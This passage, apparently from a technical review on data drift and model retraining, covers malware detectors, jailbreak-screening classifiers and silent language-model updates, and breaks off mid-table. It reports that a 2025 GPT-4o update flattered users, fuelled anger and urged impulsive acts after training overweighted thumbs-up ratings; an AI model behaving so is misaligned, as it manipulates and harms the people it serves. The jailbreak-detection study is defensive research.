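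When the need for updates comes in bursts, a trigger should have an advantage over a fixed schedule. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025) followed three models of complications after surgery from 2014 to 2023. A monitor that prompted an update whenever calibration slipped did so 12 times in total, eight of them in 2014 and 2020. A yearly schedule would have needed 30 updates. The updates kept all three models calibrated but restored accuracy only in the model for readmissions.

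*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (2022) applied the same idea to COVID-19 patients in New York. After every 500 patients, the system checked calibration on the latest 2,000 and updated the model if the predictions were too far off. The updated models always did better than the original ones through successive waves. This shows that updating helped, but not that updating when a check fails works better than updating on a schedule.

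Subasri and colleagues found that updating after a detected shift worked better than updating at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days. However, they seem to have tuned the trigger's settings on the same period they used to test it. They also report that triggered updating raised the AUC by 0.44 over a model that never changed. This figure is probably an error. An AUC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to average 0.56 or less, barely better than guessing, although it had scored between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main groups of patients they describe. The size of the benefit is therefore unclear.

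None of these studies put a price on retraining. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, did, using seven datasets that include electricity prices, flight delays and online reviews. Their total cost is

α × (number of retrains) + (sum of the error rates in all periods),

where α is the cost of one retrain, measured in mistakes. With α = 0.1, retraining costs as much as getting 10% of one period's predictions wrong. They compared detectors and schedules with a method of their own, which forecasts how accurate the current model and a retrained one would be, then retrains if the likely savings justify the cost. These are the results for electricity prices:

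| Method | Retrains, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 | Retrains, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN (5% setting) | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| Fixed schedule, chosen from past data | 1.0 | 2.54 | 1.0 | 3.34 |
| Forecasting method | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Perfect knowledge of the future | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0.0 | 2.68 |

ADWIN retrained once on average whether the retraining cost was low or high, because a drift detector does not take that cost into account. This was far too seldom when the cost was low and once too often when it was high. The forecasting method retrained more when the cost was low and less when it was high, but at the low cost it still retrained less than half as often as it should have.

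When results are averaged over a range of prices, ADWIN at this setting beat the fixed schedule on six of the seven datasets. The other two detectors, at the same setting, beat the schedule on only two datasets, both artificial. So whether a trigger beats a schedule depends on the detector. The forecasting method had the lowest cost on six datasets and came a close second on flight delays.

Regol and colleagues also derived a quick check on whether retraining can be worthwhile at all. Let L be the most that the error rate in any period can change when the training data are one period newer. Over T periods, the best plan then contains at most

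T − √(α/L)

retrains. With eight periods and L = 0.01, the limit is four retrains if α = 0.1. If α = 0.9, the result is negative, so it is cheapest to leave the model alone. The check relies on a good estimate of L, and a jump such as the new record system in Boston can make an estimate from calm years far too low.

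## Records from security classifiers and language models

Unlike the hospital models in the previous section, a malware detector faces people who profit when it fails and can change their programs in response. *Trident* (2026) describes this as a cat-and-mouse game in which a classifier trained at one point in time gradually gets worse. A language model that a company rents, by contrast, can change its behaviour overnight if the supplier replaces it, even when the users and their questions stay the same.

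### How opponents shape drift

A detector can speed up the drift that makes it obsolete. Suppose 95% of malware is of a familiar type, of which the detector misses 5%, and the rest is of an unfamiliar type, of which it misses 80%. If attackers in each round copy whatever got past the detector in the previous one, the mix changes quickly:

| Round | Unfamiliar type's share of malware | Malware missed overall |
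|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9% |
| 2 | 46% | 39% |
| 3 | 93% | 75% |

This is mixture drift, because the shares of the two types change but the types themselves don't. The ratio of unfamiliar to familiar malware grows 16-fold each round, since the detector misses the unfamiliar type 16 times as often. If it missed 40% of the familiar type, the ratio would only double. The better a detector is at catching known malware, the more attackers gain by switching to an unfamiliar type. Real attackers don't all switch at once, so the change usually takes longer than three rounds.

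An opponent can also deliberately change slowly, and a monitor that updates itself may then adapt to each small step without raising an alarm, much as a moving reference window can miss a gradual change.

### Testing malware detectors in time order

Researchers used to test most malware detectors on apps from the same period as the training data. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this inflated the detectors' scores. The study tested two published detectors using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. It scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious apps that are flagged).

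The two detectors scored 91% and 83% when data from 2014, 2015 and 2016 was mixed at random, but 58% and 32% when Pendlebury and colleagues trained them on 2014 and tested them on the two later years. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and random mixing puts members of nearly every family into the training data, including families that did not yet exist when a real detector would have been trained.

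An unrealistically high share of malware can hide the decline. With 90% malware in both the training and the test data, the time-ordered scores were 94% and 96%. These scores are little evidence of resistance to drift, because a detector that flagged every app would score 95% on the same test.

Pendlebury and colleagues proposed comparing detectors by their area under time, which is essentially the average of their monthly scores. A neural network did best over the two years, at 64%, although the detector that averaged 58% was ahead for the first few months. The measure does not capture how performance changes over time. A detector that scores 90% for one year and 30% for the next has the same area under time as one that declines steadily from 90% to 30%. An extended version of the paper, *TESSERACT* (2024), adds that performance may remain inconsistent over time even with retraining.

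### Jumps and recoveries

The longest record comes from Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, who collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015. They trained four kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. These are the results for one built from decision trees:

| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
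| Held-out months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The yearly scores fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, were higher again from 2019 to 2022, and fell sharply between 2023 and 2024, although the averages look like steady decay. Haque and colleagues plot the yearly scores without listing them, but the spread they report for 2016–2017 implies that F1 fell from about 87% in 2016 to 32% in 2017, and the share of malware caught fell from about 80% to about 20%.

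Doubtful labels could explain some of that first fall, but not most of it. Haque and colleagues labelled an app as malware if at least four antivirus programs flagged it. When they later rechecked the counts, about 24% of the malware from 2017 had lost more than half its detections, compared with 3% of the malware from 2016. Some of those apps may have been harmless all along. But even if all those from 2017 were, and the detector had correctly classified them as harmless, it would still have caught only about 26% of the real malware from that year.

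The second fall is harder to interpret because the dataset contains 41,648 malicious apps from 2022 but only 794 from 2024 and 23 from 2025, alongside about 45,000 harmless apps from each of those years. Even if neither malware nor harmless apps had changed, a detector that caught 36% of malware and wrongly flagged 1.3% of harmless apps every year (the averages for 2018–2025) would have an F1 of 52% on apps from 2022, 34% on those from 2024 and 3% on those from 2025.

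The improvement from 2019 to 2022 must come from the apps, since the detector stayed the same. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) reports a similar recovery among detectors of malicious JavaScript packages. One machine-learning detector's performance fell by 48 percentage points in 2023 because malicious packages had become simpler and so looked more like harmless ones. It partly recovered in 2024 and 2025 because another kind of attack, which it could already detect, became common. A rule-based tool also recovered, but because its maintainers had updated the rules. The two recoveries would look alike on a performance chart, although only the rule-based tool had been adapted.

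Detector performance fell in different years in different studies. In *MARD* (2026), Android detectors with fixed features held up in 2017 and 2018 but dropped steeply from 2019, when Haque and colleagues' detector began to do better. A detector that kept learning stayed at an F1 of about 90% until 2019 but fell to 71% in 2021. These records therefore don't show a single moment when Android malware changed. When a detector fails depends on its training data and which apps the researchers chose. *MARD*'s own system, which uses language models to work out what an app is trying to do, stayed above 84% in all five years. However, the language models may have learned about this malware from text written later, which would not have been available to a detector in 2017.

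Other records are smoother. In *AsmRAG* (2026), a standard malware detector scored 94.8%, 93.6%, 92.2% and 90.5% on four consecutive parts of test data from June 2023 to December 2024. Haque and colleagues found a quick drop followed by a plateau on an older Android dataset, where a detector trained on 2012 data scored 86% in 2013, 67% in 2014 and an average of 68% from 2015 to 2018. *DRIFT* (2026) reports that detectors of malware-generated web addresses start with low error rates when trained on recent data, but degrade rapidly within one or two years.

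Some of these shapes may come from the way researchers date and select the apps. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) finds that dates recorded by outside services don't reliably show when apps appeared on Google Play, and that malware can reappear long after its creation. A sudden outbreak will look gradual if collectors find its copies over the following two years. Selection can also affect the shape. *McNdroid* (2026) covers nearly the same years as *LAMDA* and adds data on how apps behave while running, but it leaves out more than 40% of its apps because some of the data were missing.

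### Detectors that receive new labels every month

Regular updates don't necessarily stop the decline. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, trained ten Android detectors on apps from 2021 and ran them on apps from 2022 to 2024. At the end of each month, they updated each detector with the true labels of 400 apps, mostly those it had classified with the least confidence. Over the last 30 months, all ten still lost between 0.8 and 1.6 points of F1 per month, and the best averaged an F1 of 43.5%.

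They also ran five of the methods on three older datasets. F1 hardly changed on one, rose for almost every method on another, and declined slightly in most cases on the third. The datasets differ in their periods and training procedures, so we can't tell from this comparison why only the newest one produced a severe decline. Still, a method's stability on an old benchmark is weak evidence that it will be stable on current malware.

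Herzog and colleagues measured the decline by calculating the slope between every pair of months and taking the median. A single bad month barely affects this figure, but it can hide the shape of the curve. Suppose F1 is constant for 15 months, falls by 30 points at once, and is constant for another 15. The median slope is then −1.15 points per month, the same as for a steady decline at that rate. If the fall comes after 10 of the 30 months instead, the median slope is zero.

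Labeling the apps with the least certain predictions is only useful if a detector's confidence is lower when it is wrong. In the best case, 31% of a month's errors were among the 400 least certain predictions, compared with 12% for a random choice. Confidence also became less informative over time for most of the detectors. On one of the older datasets, with 50 labels a month, a neural network's F1 rose by 1.8 points per month, but the probability that a wrong prediction had lower confidence than a right one fell from 0.76 to 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

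### Screening requests to chatbots

Chatbot providers use classifiers to screen for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) uses about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data and then left unchanged missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

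They then used self-training to update the detector every week, without new human labels. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, the self-trained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged detector. Retraining with the true labels also gave 99.7%. In the last month of data, the unchanged detector's rate had fallen to 94.5%, while the self-trained one still caught 99.7%, whether it was retrained weekly or monthly.

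This depended on a good start. When Piet and colleagues trained the first detector on one week of labelled data instead of a month, self-training helped much less. Here are the shares of jailbreaks caught when the detector flagged 0.3% of harmless requests:

| Retraining | Own predictions as labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Every week | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Every month | 95.6% | 99.8% |
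| Every two months | 95.5% | 99.6% |

At a looser threshold, which flagged 1% of harmless requests, the self-trained detector scored 96.3% to 97.5%, below the unchanged detector's 98.0% at every interval. By that measure it had collapsed, though only slightly. The difference may be due to chance, because Piet and colleagues ran this experiment only once, and the unchanged detector's score in their main experiment had a margin of error of 2 points.

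Most of the jailbreak traffic is simulated. About 3,000 of the prompts come from a set of 76 that users posted and voted on at a website. For each day, Piet and colleagues randomly sampled ten, favouring those with the most votes or the fastest-growing totals, and they filled gaps in the voting record by linear interpolation. Some of the smoothness of the drift therefore comes from how they built the data.

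The result is a mixture drift in which new prompts appear and gain popularity alongside old ones. Self-training failed under mixture drift on Kumar and colleagues' rotated digits. It worked here, probably because even the unchanged detector recognised most of the new prompts, so few of the labels were wrong. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, so their data can show how jailbreaks changed in general but not how attackers would respond to this defence.

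A second system, built for sudden changes, tests whether a prompt that leads to one harmful answer reliably produces other harmful answers, regardless of how familiar the prompt looks. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks while flagging 1% of harmless requests, which is worse than the retrained detector. It outperformed that detector on two types of computer-generated jailbreak that were absent from the training data, catching 51% and 79% of the successful ones, compared with 10% and 14% for the retrained detector.

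On the original, slowly changing data, adding the monitor to the detector raised the share of jailbreaks caught only from 99.8% to 99.9%, and raised the share of harmless requests flagged from 1% to 1.1%. Judged on that data alone, the monitor would have seemed not worth its cost.

### How a language model's knowledge ages

A language model learns from text written before a cutoff date, so its knowledge becomes outdated as the world changes. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) studied how to keep models current, using 114 monthly snapshots of the web from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on the first snapshot, updated them with each later one, and measured how well every version predicted unseen text from each month.

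A model trained only on the newest month predicted that month well but forgot much of the older material after a few years. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes older text into each update. But if every month receives an equal share, the newest makes up less than 1% of the final update, and the model learns too little from it. Li and colleagues did better by giving half of each update to the newest month and dividing the other half among all earlier ones. With a peak learning rate that declined over the years, this method nearly matched a series of models retrained from scratch every two years and used 2.6 times less computation.

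The best amount of old text to replay depended on the subject. Replay helped with mathematics and the documentation of NumPy, a mature software library, but hurt performance on the programming site Stack Overflow and the documentation of PyTorch, a library that changes quickly. In learning theory, the best window length similarly depends on the speed of drift.

The overall share of a language model's answers that are outdated grows slowly because thousands of facts change on different dates. Each change can still be abrupt. For example, a model that names the old president is wrong from the day a new one takes office. A company whose users ask mostly about one software library could therefore see the model's error rate jump on the day a new version comes out.

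### Behaviour that changes overnight

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, released on 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports the company's explanation that training had given too much weight to users' immediate thumbs-up ratings.

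Updates of this kind are routine. Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch. The supplier knows the date of each change in advance, as the hospital in Boston did when it replaced its record system, but the supplier's customers may not.

Outsiders have tried to measure such changes. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) examines how strongly an AI evaluator influences agents that adapt to its judgements. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, the index of influence averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026. In June, with the same procedure and the same dated version of the model, it was exactly zero in all eight runs. The paper calls a silent update "the only plausible explanation". The difference is far too large to be chance, but a fault in the test software or in the connection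 to the model could also have produced eight identical zeros.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a model name that the supplier can switch to a new version without notice. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. With only two tests, we can't tell whether this happened all at once or through several smaller updates.

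A change in a single answer is much weaker evidence of drift. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every check one day, but its version the next day failed one. The paper suggests that the supplier had changed its infrastructure without announcing it. But language models often answer the same prompt differently, so ordinary variation could have caused the failure.

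Repeating the questions without an update measures that variation. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites Chen, Zaharia and Zou's comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, which found that repeated runs of the same version gave different answers in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. At the higher rate, about 35 of 500 answers would differ between two runs of an unchanged model, with a standard deviation of at most 6. A customer who saw 40 differences would have no reason to suspect an update, but 60 would be strong evidence of one.

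Undisclosed changes also affect people who never run such tests. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that customers may not be using the model described in compliance documents, which makes published evaluations a less reliable guide to the deployed system.

### A change in the model or in the world

When a rented model starts making more mistakes, the customer needs to know whether the model or the questions have changed. Suppose a customer-service model answered 90% of questions correctly in January and 78% in June. Running both versions of the model on both sets of questions might give:

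| | January's questions | June's questions |
|---|---|---|
| January's model | 90% | 84% |
| June's model | 85% | 78% |

The old model scores 6 points lower on the new questions than on the old ones. The new model scores 5 points lower than the old model on the old questions. The remaining point of the drop arises because the update lowered scores slightly more on the new questions than on the old ones.

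The malware studies with fixed detectors belong in the top row of this table because only the data changed. The repeated tests of GPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 belong in the left column. A customer can fill in that column by asking the same saved questions every day, provided the correct answers don't depend on the date. If the score drops by more than its usual variation, the model or its settings have changed, and the daily scores show when.

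The top right cell is harder to obtain because January's model must still be available in June. If the supplier has withdrawn it, the customer knows the update lowered the score on the old questions by 5 points, but can't tell how much of the other 7 comes from the new questions themselves and how much from the new model's handling of them.

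## How benchmarks differ from real drift, and what a robustness test should vary

When the data reaching a deployed model drifts, someone has to work out afterwards what changed and when. Benchmark designers avoid this by creating the drift themselves or by choosing historical data that drifted in the way they want to study. Either way, they fix the shape of the drift before any method runs, and that choice can determine which method looks best.

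### Artificial drift

Komorniczak describes seven software generators that researchers use to test drift detectors. One of them, SEA, draws three numbers for each observation. The class depends only on whether the sum of two of these numbers passes a threshold, and SEA creates drift by changing that threshold.

A rule that switches at a set time gives researchers an exact date for the drift, which they need to measure detection delay. But the resulting data lack the daily cycles, missing values and unrelated changes that cause false alarms in real data. The drift may also have little effect on the model's accuracy. Suppose the two numbers vary evenly between 0 and 10 and the threshold moves from 8 to 9. Only 8.5% of observations change class, so a model that never adapts loses at most 8.5 points of accuracy. When Komorniczak ran a classifier on all seven generators, accuracy stayed almost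 level on Sine and AGRAWAL despite the drifts, so a detector could miss every change in a Sine stream with little loss of accuracy. On StreamLearn and OWDSG, accuracy fell sharply after each drift.

Another common design rotates the data by equal steps. Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, rotated handwritten digits and two interlocking crescents of points by 18 degrees at a time. They trained models on the first 15 positions and tested them on the last five. Their method, LoTiC, adds a small correction to a pretrained model and learns how the correction evolves. In the main version, part of the correction follows exp(tW), where t is time and W is a fixed matrix, so the same transformation repeats at every step. A rotation by equal angles obeys a law of exactly this kind. These are the errors with the smallest model that they tried on each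 dataset:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | LoTiC | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating crescents | 18.5% | 0.6% | 97% |
| Rotating digits | 20.0% | 8.6% | 57% |
| Yearbook portraits | 13.8% | 9.3% | 33% |
| Titles of research papers | 54.1% | 51.8% | 4% |
| News headlines | 29.2% | 28.4% | 3% |

The method is most impressive where the next step is certain to repeat the last one, but news topics don't change that predictably. The rotation test also partly tests recurrence, because 20 steps of 18 degrees complete a circle, so the last test position is only 18 degrees from the first training position.

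Benchmarks that gradually increase image corruption make adaptation easier in a different way. They start with images the model still recognises and pass through every intermediate severity, which provides the small steps that a model needs when it labels its own data. In real use, image quality may change slowly, as when fog lifts, but it can also change suddenly, as when mud hits a camera lens.

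### What Wild-Time selected

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) uses dated records instead of artificial drift. It has six tasks from five datasets, with models trained on earlier years and tested on later ones. Yao and colleagues chose datasets that had a natural change over time, a substantial fall in performance and "gradual performance drops between consecutive periods of time". They reasoned that other benchmarks already covered sudden shifts, and that models can extrapolate more easily from gradual ones.

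The table gives accuracy, except for hospital deaths, where it gives the AUC. Ordinary training pools all the training years and ignores the dates.

| Task | Ordinary training: held-out early data | Ordinary training: later years | Trained on all years mixed: later years | Best of 12 other methods: later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook: gender from school portraits | 98.0% | 79.5% | 94.6% | 84.3% |
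| Land use from satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% | 57.8% | 54.1% |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% | 57.2% | 66.4% |
| Death in hospital | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| News category from HuffPost headlines | 79.4% | 70.4% | 78.1% | 71.2% |
| Subject of a research paper from its title | 53.8% | 45.9% | 52.1% | 50.4% |

The paper's abstract reports an average drop of 20%. With ordinary training, scores drop by an average of 11.5 points from the first column to the second, or 15% of the original score.

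Even these falls are larger than a company should expect, on average, when it deploys a model on an arbitrary date. For each dataset, Yao and colleagues tried a range of dates for dividing early from late data and kept the one with the largest gap in accuracy.

The mixed column shows how much of each fall comes from outdated training data. If the later years were simply harder, training on all years would not help much. Training on all years helps on five of the six tasks, but on readmission it lowers accuracy from 61.3% to 57.2%. Yao and colleagues still count all six as evidence that drift caused the fall, although the later readmission patients may just have been harder to predict.

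Yao and colleagues rejected two other datasets. On a weather dataset covering about a year, training on all months mixed made little difference to accuracy in the later months (47.6% against 46.1%), so there was no clear drop to study. They rejected the other dataset, which concerns how strongly drugs bind to proteins, because performance fell suddenly in 2017. Predictions for later years from a model trained on 2013 to 2016 had a correlation of 0.357 with the true values, compared with 0.724 for a model trained on all years mixed.

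But 2017 was also the first test year, and the evidence for a sudden fall is the gap between the best score on held-out early data and the score in 2017. The six tasks they kept also have gaps between early and late data. Choosing the dividing date with the largest gap makes a jump more likely to fall exactly on that date, where it's hardest to distinguish from the usual drop in score on future data.

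Because its datasets were selected by outcome, the benchmark also can't be used to estimate how often deployed models decline, or how often they decline gradually. Datasets that behaved otherwise were excluded. The drug data would have been a severe test of robustness, but a method can score well on Wild-Time without being tested on it.

### Whether the drift in Wild-Time is gradual

The criterion applies to the performance curve, which can have a different shape from the underlying drift, and yearly averages can make a jump look gradual. Even these curves don't all decline steadily. On Yearbook, accuracy fluctuated a great deal, and models did better on portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986. If the models had simply become more outdated each year, they would have done worse on the later portraits.

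The hospital tasks use MIMIC-IV, a database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. To protect patients' privacy, it gives the year of admission only to within three years, so the test period is two blocks, 2014–2016 and 2017–2019, which are too few to show whether a change was gradual or abrupt. The models predict from diagnosis and treatment codes, and US hospitals moved to a new version of the diagnosis codes in October 2015, midway through the first block. If that switch affected these data, a benchmark of gradual drift contains an abrupt change much like the hospital's earlier change of record system.

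### Thirteen methods and what came after

Yao and colleagues compared ordinary training with 12 alternatives. Four update the model period by period, five look for patterns that hold in every period, two first learn from unlabeled images, and one averages the model's weights over the course of training.

None of the methods was consistently better than ordinary training. Elastic weight consolidation, which updates the model while limiting changes to its most important weights, did best on readmission and research papers. But it was 10 points worse than ordinary training on satellite images, and its AUC was 0.11 lower on hospital deaths. Weight averaging led on Yearbook by 4.8 points, but the standard deviation of ordinary training over three runs was 6.2 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

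The clearest gain was on research papers. All four methods that update period by period scored between 50.2% and 50.4%, compared with 45.9% for ordinary training, and results varied little between runs. These methods finish training on the newest data, which helps when vocabulary moves steadily from one field to another. For example, "neural network attack" was once mainly a security topic and later became common in machine learning.

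Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested whether a model's past can predict its future. They updated models month by month or year by year on news text and four of the Wild-Time datasets. Then they tried to improve on the latest version by averaging it with older ones, by shrinking its weights, or by extending the latest trend in its weights:

θ_future = θ_now + α × (θ_now − θ_previous).

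No method consistently beat using the latest version of the model. Shrinking the weights helped with news text but not on Wild-Time. For news summaries, the step size α was chosen using future data, and the best value was often below 1 and sometimes negative. A negative value means that stepping back toward the old model worked better than stepping forward, so the weights had no steady trend to extend.

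Cai and colleagues had more success a year later. LoTiC came first in nine of their ten comparisons on real data, including all those on Yearbook and HuffPost, although the gains on text classification were small. On research papers, with the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3, updating year by year had a lower error than LoTiC (41.8% against 42.6%).

The choice of language model mattered more than the choice of method on HuffPost. Switching from a small model to Llama 3 cut the error of ordinary training from 29.2% to 19.3%, and LoTiC then lowered it only to 19.0%. But the test headlines date from 2016 to 2018, and Llama 3's training data includes text written later. Its advantage may come partly from text about the events in the headlines, which a model deployed in 2015 could not have been trained on.

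Some later studies rely heavily on Yearbook. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies a reweighting method to networks already trained for Wild-Time, but only on this dataset, partly because trained networks for the others were not available. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) uses Yearbook and the satellite images to test new measures of adaptation, and treats Yearbook as an example of smooth drift. The models' accuracy on Yearbook did not change smoothly, though hairstyles and photographic fashions may well do so.

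### Testing on recorded streams

Wild-Time covers images, text and medical codes. *OEBench* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) covers tables of numbers, such as sensor readings and sales, with 55 real streams. In 80% of them, drift detectors found a difference between neighbouring windows more than 10% of the time. Some of these alarms may be false, because no one knows when drift truly occurred in these streams. The count also probably misses much of the gradual drift, because comparing neighbouring windows detects jumps much better than slow change (see the section on detection theory).

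Diao and colleagues found that several common recommendations failed on some real streams. More training data, larger stores of past examples and larger ensembles did not always improve accuracy, because old data could mislead the model after a change. Removing outliers sometimes did harm, since an apparent outlier may be a valid observation. Earlier support for these recommendations came mostly from artificial streams or from a narrow range of real ones.

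This is good evidence that results on artificial streams may not transfer to real ones, but it doesn't show which feature of real data is responsible. The real streams differ from artificial ones in missing values, outliers and noise, as well as in the shape of their drift.

Recorded streams can also mislead. In the Electricity dataset, one of the most widely used, the task is to predict whether the price of electricity will go up or down. Žliobaitė pointed out in 2013 that neighbouring labels in it tend to agree, so even random drift alarms can raise a model's accuracy. Suppose each label matches the one before it 85% of the time. A rule that repeats the last label is then 85% accurate without using any inputs, and a model that keeps restarting on the newest few labels behaves much like this rule. Its high accuracy would look like successful adaptation even if the relation between inputs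 and prices never changed. Any test on such data should therefore include the rule that repeats the last label as a baseline.

One of two promising ways to combine realistic data with a known change is to change the physical conditions. Diao and colleagues describe how Souza and colleagues (2020) recorded insects with sensors and altered the temperature. The sensor readings are real, and the experimenter knows when conditions changed. In principle, the temperature can jump, climb slowly or cycle between the same two values.

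The other is to learn the change from past records. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this in *NeurBench* to test database components that use machine learning, such as those that plan how to run a query. They trained a generative model on one snapshot of a database, such as film ratings from 2013, and a second model on how later snapshots differed. Together, the models produce new data with a chosen amount of drift while keeping relations such as the one between a film's rating and its number of votes.

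The amount of drift is a "drift factor" between 0 and 1, based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. The factor makes magnitude adjustable, but it doesn't equal the share of data that is new. If the old and new data don't overlap and half the data are new, the factor is 0.31 rather than 0.5. It also doesn't measure how far values move. If every customer in the earlier shop example spends exactly €50, a rise to €52.50 and a rise to €100 both have a drift factor of 1.

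NeurBench's standard procedure is to train a component on the original data and test it on the drifted version. This varies the magnitude of the change but not its width or path, because there are no intermediate versions of the data.

### When an alarm counts as correct

Even when researchers know the date of a change, they must decide which alarms count as detections. Cerqueira and colleagues accept any alarm from the start of a change until a fixed time after its end. They do this so that the permitted delay always means the time allowed after the change is complete, however long the change lasts.

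The rule favours late detectors when change is slow. Suppose the permitted delay is 2,000 observations and the old model makes 30 extra mistakes per 100 observations from the new distribution. One change is abrupt, and the other is a mixture drift in which the new distribution's share rises steadily over 2,000 observations.

| Change | Alarm, observations after the start | Extra mistakes before the alarm | Score |
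|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 1,000 | 300 | Correct |
| Abrupt | 2,001 | 600 | Missed |
| Gradual | 1,000 | 75 | Correct |
| Gradual | 4,000 | 900 | Correct |

The last alarm counts as timely, even though the model makes more extra mistakes before it than in any other row. Counting those mistakes would put abrupt and gradual drift on the same scale. It would also avoid penalizing harmless delays, such as those early in a slow drift.

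Cerqueira and colleagues also measure delay directly, from the start of the change, and divide it by the permitted delay. They say the result ranges from 0 to 1, but it would be 2 for the last alarm in the table. The measure leaves out missed changes, so a detector that catches only the easiest changes can appear fast.

Another problem is that repeated alarms can inflate recall. In their basic definition, every alarm within the accepted period counts as a separate success. A detector that raises ten alarms during one change and none during another therefore has a recall of 10/11, or 91%, although it missed half the changes. They also define "episode recall", which counts each change once and would be 50% here.

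### Why accuracy is a poor substitute

Researchers who don't know when drift occurred often judge a detector by the accuracy of the model it updates. Komorniczak tested this practice with an artificial detector that raised alarms at random. Komorniczak rebuilt the classifier after each alarm and compared the resulting accuracy with eight measures of detection quality over 500 streams.

Accuracy was most closely related to the share of missed changes. Higher accuracy went with fewer misses, but also with more false alarms and with alarms farther from the true changes. A detector that raises many alarms will catch most changes by luck, and each rebuild gives the model fresh data. The accuracy measure includes no penalty for unnecessary rebuilds.

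Later detection was more strongly associated with higher accuracy under gradual and incremental drift than under abrupt drift. A model rebuilt early in a slow change learns from data that will soon be out of date, so the best time to detect a change may not be the best time to rebuild. These associations were moderate at most, and the number of random alarms rose with the number of true changes, so Komorniczak's experiment can't fully separate their effects.

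Komorniczak also cites a 2017 study by Bifet in which rebuilding the classifier after a fixed number of observations gave better accuracy than every detector tested. Detectors may still be useful, but there is no evidence that a detector's timing helps until it beats a schedule that ignores the data.

The number of labels each strategy needs could change which one is best. *Towards Computational Performance Engineering for Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection* (Werner, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) compared four strategies on forest cover data. Leaving the model unchanged needed no new labels but had the lowest accuracy. Retraining every 5,000 observations was much more accurate but needed every label. A detector that tracks the inputs was slightly more accurate than that and needed only half the labels. STUDD, which monitors how well a second model imitates the first, fell between the unchanged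 and regularly retrained models in accuracy. It took by far the longest to run but needed only 3% of the labels, so a company that pays an expert for each label might well prefer it to regular retraining.

### A test that separates the effects

A fair comparison of drift shapes should change one property at a time. The method in Shaker and Hüllermeier's *Recovery Analysis for Adaptive Learning from Non-Stationary Data Streams* is a useful starting point. It takes two stable streams, A and B, and creates a third that moves from A to B by sampling from both. For example, a model that rates red wine might gradually be given white wine instead. The same learner runs on all three streams, so its performance on A and B shows what it can achieve without drift.

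Using the same A and B in every run keeps the magnitude constant under any distance measure, so the experimenter can make the width zero, short or long without changing it. To vary the path, the test also needs incremental versions, which require real or generated data from intermediate states because mixing samples from A and B doesn't produce them.

The stable streams also show how much of the drop in accuracy is unavoidable. Suppose the model for A is 90% accurate on A and 60% on B, and the model for B has the reverse accuracies. Halfway through a mixture drift, a learner that can only choose between the two models gets 75% at best. Shaker and Hüllermeier measure recovery from the moment performance falls below 95% of its level on A to the moment it reaches 95% of its level on B. Even with both models ready and the mixture known, this learner would spend 87% of the nominal drift width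 below those levels. Recovery times for different drift widths are therefore comparable only after subtracting this unavoidable part.

A small calculation shows why the test also needs recurrence, a stream without change, late labels and a worst-period score. Take the sensor with a noise level of 1 and follow it for 10,000 readings. One model always predicts the original mean of 0. Another retrains every 1,000 readings by averaging the newest 1,000 labelled readings. The jump comes at reading 2,500, and both climbs run from there to reading 7,500. The table gives the average squared errors in estimating the current mean:

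| Path of the mean | Path length | Unchanged | Retrained | Retrained, worst block of 1,000 | Retrained, labels 1,000 readings late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
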